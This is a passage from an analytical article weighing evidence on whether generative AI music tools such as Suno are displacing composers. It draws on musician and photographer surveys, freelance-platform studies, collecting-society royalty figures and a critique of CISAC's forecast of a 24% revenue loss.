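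| APRA AMCOS, the Australian and New Zealand society | 4,274 | 38% |
| SGAE, the Spanish society | 1,257 | 34% |

The surveys differ in their questions and dates, but the obvious reason for the two highest figures is that software companies surveyed their own users. A survey about lost work could be skewed in the opposite direction if it mainly attracted people who had lost some.

The published survey results for musicians don't show how many have lost work to generative AI, but there are figures for British photographers. In a survey by the Association of Photographers, 58% of respondents said they had lost work to it, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). About 600 of an estimated 3,000 members replied, so about 348 people reported a loss. The share of all members who had lost work could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if nobody else had,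 to 92%, if everyone who didn't reply had. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey doesn't provide enough information to narrow it.

The photographers who replied also reported a 10% rise in income over the year. They may have found other work, raised their prices, or lost mainly their lowest-paid jobs to AI. A composer could also lose commissions to AI without earning less, so a useful survey would cover both lost commissions and income.

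A survey measuring AI's effect on composers would also need an earlier survey for comparison. Planet Hugill (2022), a classical music blog, reported on a survey by the Ivors Academy, a British association of songwriters and composers. 44% of respondents said their commissions had become less frequent since the start of their careers, and 46% said fees per minute of music had fallen or stayed the same. That was in November 2022, before song generators like Suno were available, so finding the same 44% today would not show that AI had made things worse. The comparison is imperfect for advertising and games, because over 60% of the respondents had written for the BBC or one of its ensembles.

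The Ivors Academy and the Musicians' Union have also surveyed media composers about commissions, contracts and buyouts, but no results are known. They invited all composers to take part and offered entry in a draw for a £100 voucher. The prize might attract some people without strong opinions, but it wouldn't make the sample random.

### Freelance jobs before and after AI

Freelance platforms record what clients order, so their data doesn't depend on the reports of worried musicians. Economists usually compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, before and after a new program comes out. Suppose weekly orders for writing fall from 100 to 75 while orders for manual work fall from 100 to 95. A weak economy may have reduced both, so the researchers attribute only the extra 20 lost orders to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two kinds of work would have changed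 by the same amount without AI.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises one such study, by Demirci and colleagues. After ChatGPT came out, postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with more manual jobs. Postings for image work fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

The study can't provide a figure for composers because it put audio work in the manual group, which it used to estimate what would have happened without AI. It therefore couldn't measure AI's effect on that group. This was reasonable for a study of ChatGPT, which produced text, but the study doesn't cover later programs that produce songs.

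News reports give conflicting accounts of the result for audio editing. Workplace Insight's *GenAI is already driving down demand for freelancers* reports that postings fell by 13% in a group of jobs that includes data entry, video editing and audio editing. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes the impact on audio and video editing as minimal. Neither account is much evidence about composers, who do different work from audio editors.

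A newer study, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), also doesn't measure the effect of song generators. It used contracts on the freelance platform Upwork to test how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predicted whether clients would hire them, and whether this changed after ChatGPT's release. In the jobs most exposed to AI, experience and skills came to matter less and price mattered more. But according to UCLA Anderson Review, audio and music production had an exposure score of 0.0. The score reflects how much of a job a language model could do, so it doesn't cover song generators such as Suno. If the same pattern holds for those tools, well-known composers could lose some of their advantage over cheaper ones, but the study didn't test this.

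*Creative work in the age of generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) compares American artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models. It found no clear early fall in earnings in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, with most estimates near zero and a few slightly positive. The results for employment were less consistent, and some suggested slower growth in the more exposed occupations. The study is fairly good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay after late 2022, but weak evidence about composers, because the main threat to them is music generators, which arrived later.

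Hours changed more clearly than earnings in Makridis's data. One of his explanations is that artists work more intensively and try more versions of the same piece for no more pay. If this happened to composers, they would earn less per hour even with the same annual income.

The closest study of competition from generated work, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), covers illustrators on Pixiv. Artists use the site to share drawings, many of them of characters from franchises such as Pokémon. AI images flooded some franchises more than others. Illustrators who drew characters from the most affected franchises reduced their uploads more than other illustrators did, and those facing more AI competition spread their work over more franchises. The image generators made the same product as the illustrators, just as Suno makes the same product as composers. But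 the researchers measured uploads, and an artist can stop posting drawings without losing a paid commission.

No known study of this kind isolates composers. Researchers could conduct one by comparing how orders for composition and orders for work that a song generator can't do, such as recording a live concert, changed after Suno became popular.

Totals for a whole platform are less useful. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* reports that the number of active buyers on Fiverr fell from 4.3 million in late 2022 to 3.6 million at the end of 2024 and 3.1 million in December 2025. The decline sped up from about 10% in 2024 to 14% in 2025, when AI music was spreading quickly. But the count includes buyers in every category, from logos to data entry, and it was already falling before many people used song generators.

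*AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (Axios, 2025) cites Upwork's own data, which suggest that AI mainly replaces simple, repetitive jobs. But *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (INFORMS, 2025) describes a study in which the highest-earning freelancers had the largest losses. Either could be true of music, because a generator can easily replace a cheap background loop, while a client saves more by not hiring an expensive composer.

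### Royalties and publishers' income

Collecting societies have much better income data than any survey, and the royalties they collect have kept growing. CISAC (2025) reported a total of €13.97 billion for all the arts in 2024, up 6.6%. The total rose another 11.3% in 2025, to about €15.5 billion, according to Schlinger (2026) in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*.

About 52% of the 2025 increase in CISAC's reported collections came from including the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriters' royalties from American streaming services, for the first time. Without it, collections would have grown by about 5.4%, slightly less than in 2024.

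The research company MIDiA estimated that music publishers' revenue also grew, by almost 10% to $12.2 billion (Schlinger, 2026, *Midia sieht starkes Wachstum im Music Publishing*). Revenue from recordings rose by 6.4% to $31.7 billion in 2025 (Szczepanski, 2026, *Global Music Report 2026*).

These totals could easily rise even if composers for advertisements lost much of their income. The societies collected roughly €14 billion in music royalties in 2025. If advertising composers received 2% of that and then lost half their share, the total would fall by 1%, while ordinary growth from streaming would add several times as much. The societies also don't collect commission fees, so these figures don't fall when an agency uses a Suno track instead of paying a composer a $5,000 buyout.

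Royalties from television and radio, which are a little closer to advertising, fell by about 3% in 2025 to €3.31 billion. They had fallen by 5.3% in 2023 and risen slightly in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. The larger drop came before song generators were in wide use. Many broadcasters pay for a blanket licence that covers all the music they play. Its price doesn't automatically fall when one commercial uses a generated tune, so an advertising composer could lose their share of the royalties without the total changing.

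National results also don't show whether composers for commercials did well, since they may have lost work while concerts and streaming grew. APRA AMCOS (2026) reported record results for 2025–26 in the region where Wilczek had closed his studio. In Switzerland, SUISA also had a record year, and its income from performances exceeded its income from broadcasting for the first time.

Music Week reported that PRS's video game revenue rose 179% in 2024. This figure doesn't measure how many new scores game studios commissioned. A single new licensing deal with a large company could cause such a jump, and some of the money presumably went to songwriters whose existing songs appear in games.

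The totals also don't separate the revenue of music libraries, which probably compete most directly with generators. A collecting society could use its own records to compare members who earn mainly from commercials with members who earn mainly from concerts, and see whether their incomes diverged after 2024. This comparison would leave out commission fees, but it would cover members who never answer surveys.

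### How CISAC's forecast works

The best-known forecast of losses comes from CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), which announced that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. The consulting firm PMP Strategy did the study, using market data, workshops and interviews with about 50 people in the music and audiovisual industries. It separately calculated how much AI music would be worth, how much creators would lose, and how much the companies selling AI music tools would earn.

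For the first, PMP expected revenue from music streaming to grow from €36 billion in 2023 to €57 billion in 2028. It assumed that AI music would by then account for about 20% of revenue on ordinary streaming services, or about €10 billion that would otherwise have gone to human music. New services built around generated music would add about €1.4 billion. PMP also expected AI to take 57% of the market for music that businesses buy for uses such as advertisements, social media and shops, a share worth another €5 billion. The total is about €16 billion.

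Most of that money would not have gone to songwriters and composers. PMP puts their share of streaming revenue at 8.2%, with most of the rest going to streaming services, labels and performers. If AI music takes €10 billion from human music, songwriters and composers lose about €0.8 billion at that share. PMP estimates their loss from streaming at €0.9 billion.

For the second calculation, PMP forecast what collecting societies would receive for music in 2028 without AI. That amount is coincidentally also about €16 billion. PMP then estimated that AI would take 30% of digital royalties, 22% of television and radio royalties, and 22% of royalties from live and background music. Digital royalties include those from social media and video streaming as well as music services.

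Out of every €100 of music royalties in 2025, a little over €45 came from digital uses, about €26 from live and background music, and €24 from television and radio. PMP's rates would remove €13.50 from digital uses, €5.70 from live and background music, and €5.20 from television and radio, or about €24 in all, which is where the 24% figure comes from. Applying that percentage to €16 billion gives a loss of about €4 billion in 2028. PMP expects losses of €10 billion over the five years to 2028.

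The weakest assumptions are the loss rates of 22% and 30%. PMP took them from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts, before there was much evidence of actual losses. People in the industry know their customers well, but collecting societies also want governments to regulate AI, and CISAC used the results to ask for regulation. The 24% is therefore closer to organised expert opinion than to a measurement. Music Week adds that the forecast assumes the rules stay the same.

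PMP expects composers for films, series and games to receive fewer commissions, but its €4 billion estimate for music includes only royalties that pass through collecting societies, not upfront fees. The estimate could therefore leave out most of what a composer of game music loses, even if it is much too high for songwriters on streaming services.

### What has happened since 2024

PMP also gave intermediate figures, including a forecast that AI music would have about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025. In August 2026, AI music had less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music. On Deezer it had 1% to 3% of streams, but up to 85% of plays of AI tracks there in 2025 were fraudulent and earned nothing. If that rate still held, AI music would have less than 0.5% of paid plays on Deezer, which is less than a tenth of the revenue share PMP had forecast for 2025.

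To reach 20% in 2028, AI music would have to grow about 40-fold from Apple's figure in roughly two years. Spotify's exclusion of AI personas from recommendations and Tidal's ban make that growth harder. PMP had assumed that conditions would not change, so these rules are a partial excuse for its forecast. But they came mostly in the second half of 2026, so they can't explain why the estimate for 2025 was too high. *AI Musicians vs. Machines*, a February 2026 review by the consultancy OC&C, also found that AI had so far had a limited effect on listening.

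PMP's third calculation, of what the companies selling AI music tools would earn, has proved much more accurate. PMP expected song generators and AI production tools together to bring in about €0.6 billion in 2025. According to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), Suno's chief executive said in February 2026 that the company had passed two million paid subscribers. At $10 to $30 a month, they would pay $240 million to $720 million a year, before any discounts. People evidently pay to make AI music, though so far few others want to listen to it.

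Royalties have not fallen in the way a quick reading of the 24% might suggest.

| Source of music royalties | Share PMP expects AI to take by 2028 | Change in 2024 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 30% | +10.8% | +27.9% |
| Television and radio | 22% | +1.2% | about −3% |
| Live and background | 22% | | +7.7% |

Even if all the money from the Mechanical Licensing Collective was digital, digital royalties would have grown by about 12% without it, a little faster than in 2024. This growth doesn't disprove the forecast, because PMP was comparing income with AI to a larger income without it. Even after losing €4 billion, creators would receive about €12 billion in 2028. The evidence against the streaming part of the forecast is that people listen to so little AI music.

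The forecast for music that businesses buy can't be checked as well. In Adobe's survey, 24% of marketers used AI for music, which is well below 57%, but the survey counts marketers rather than money. A marketer who generated one track in a year counts as much as one who stopped hiring composers altogether. This part of the forecast matters most for advertising and games, and it could still be right.

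### Other reasons for less work

Shrinking advertising budgets are the most obvious alternative explanation, and Wilczek's own case supports it. But the two causes can be connected, because an agency with less money has a stronger reason to try Suno. The people who called Wilczek still needed music, and before song generators, some of them might have bought a $600 library track instead of hiring him. In that case, he would have lost the commission to the budget cut even without Suno, which replaced the sale of a library track.

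SACD, a French society for writers and directors, collected less in 2025 because of a downturn in film and television, according to Satellifacts' *SACD : niveau record des répartitions et baisse des perceptions en 2025* (2026). If producers make fewer programmes, composers get fewer commissions even if nobody uses AI.

The games industry had a similar decline. Studios laid off thousands of people in 2023 and 2024 and cancelled many games, which then no longer needed soundtracks. If this were the main reason for composers' losses, sound designers and level designers at the same studios should have lost about as much work as composers, whereas composers should have lost more if the main reason were AI music. No known data allows this comparison.

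Cheap music libraries were also taking work from composers long before Suno. PMP notes that Meta has offered creators free music since 2017, and many libraries sell subscriptions for less than the cost of one commission. If libraries were still the main cause of lost work, their sales should have risen as commissions fell. Sidran suspected that clients had stopped buying from his library too, which fits AI or smaller budgets better than competition from libraries. But one composer's suspicion is weak evidence, and his clients could have moved to a cheaper library.

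### Could cheaper music create more work?

According to *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023), a paper on a program that helps people compose, automation reduces the work needed for each piece, but composers might end up with more work overall if lower prices lead enough people to buy music they couldn't previously afford. The paper leaves open which effect will be larger, and warns that current composers may lack the skills for the new work or not want to do it.

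Suppose a composer charges $5,000 for a commission that takes her five days. With AI tools she finishes it in two days and charges $2,000, so she still earns $1,000 a day. She then needs two and a half times as many commissions to keep the same annual income. If the lower price brings her three times as many, she earns more than before.

The argument works only if clients still need the composer. An agency that generates music itself can make a hundred times as many songs without giving her any work. Standard Bank's 17 songs and Slice's 40 show that low prices can create a lot of new demand for music, but the bank's credits don't list a composer.

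Some of the new work goes to composers. Agencies offered Wilczek and the Sydney composer Antony Partos jobs fixing or copying AI-generated tracks. These jobs would not exist without AI, but they came from the kind of client that used to order whole pieces, and they presumably pay less. PMP forecast that AI music would earn about €11.4 billion on streaming services in 2028, but attributed only €1.4 billion of that, or 12%, to new demand.

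### The best case on each side

The best argument that AI is displacing composers is based on losses researchers have measured in other trades. Orders for writing and images fell by about a fifth compared with other freelance work once programs could produce them cheaply. Song generators now produce music for thousands of dollars less than a commission, and advertising agencies have told composers that they use these generators. It would be surprising if composers weren't losing work too. Most of the loss would be in upfront fees and small library licences, which royalty totals don't include, so composers could be losing a great deal of work while the industry reports record income.

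The main weakness in this argument is that advertisers may not treat music like text or pictures. A company can accept hundreds of adequate product descriptions, but it may pay extra for one good tune. Copyright problems and players' hostility to AI music also give companies reasons to keep hiring composers, so the 21% and 17% falls can't be assumed to apply to music.

The best argument that AI isn't displacing composers is that the slowdown has other causes and that much AI music doesn't replace a composer's work. Composers were reporting fewer commissions in 2022, and television royalties had their largest recent fall in 2023. Probably nobody would have commissioned a hobbyist's soundtrack or the fortieth song in a campaign. Researchers with good data on artists' pay haven't found a general collapse, and the most detailed forecast of losses has so far been about ten times too high for streaming.

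That argument is convincing for songwriters who live mainly on streaming royalties. For composers of advertising and game music, it relies mostly on a lack of data, because nobody has published their fees from before and after Suno launched. Wilczek's studio is still the clearest case of lost work, but AI was only one of two causes.
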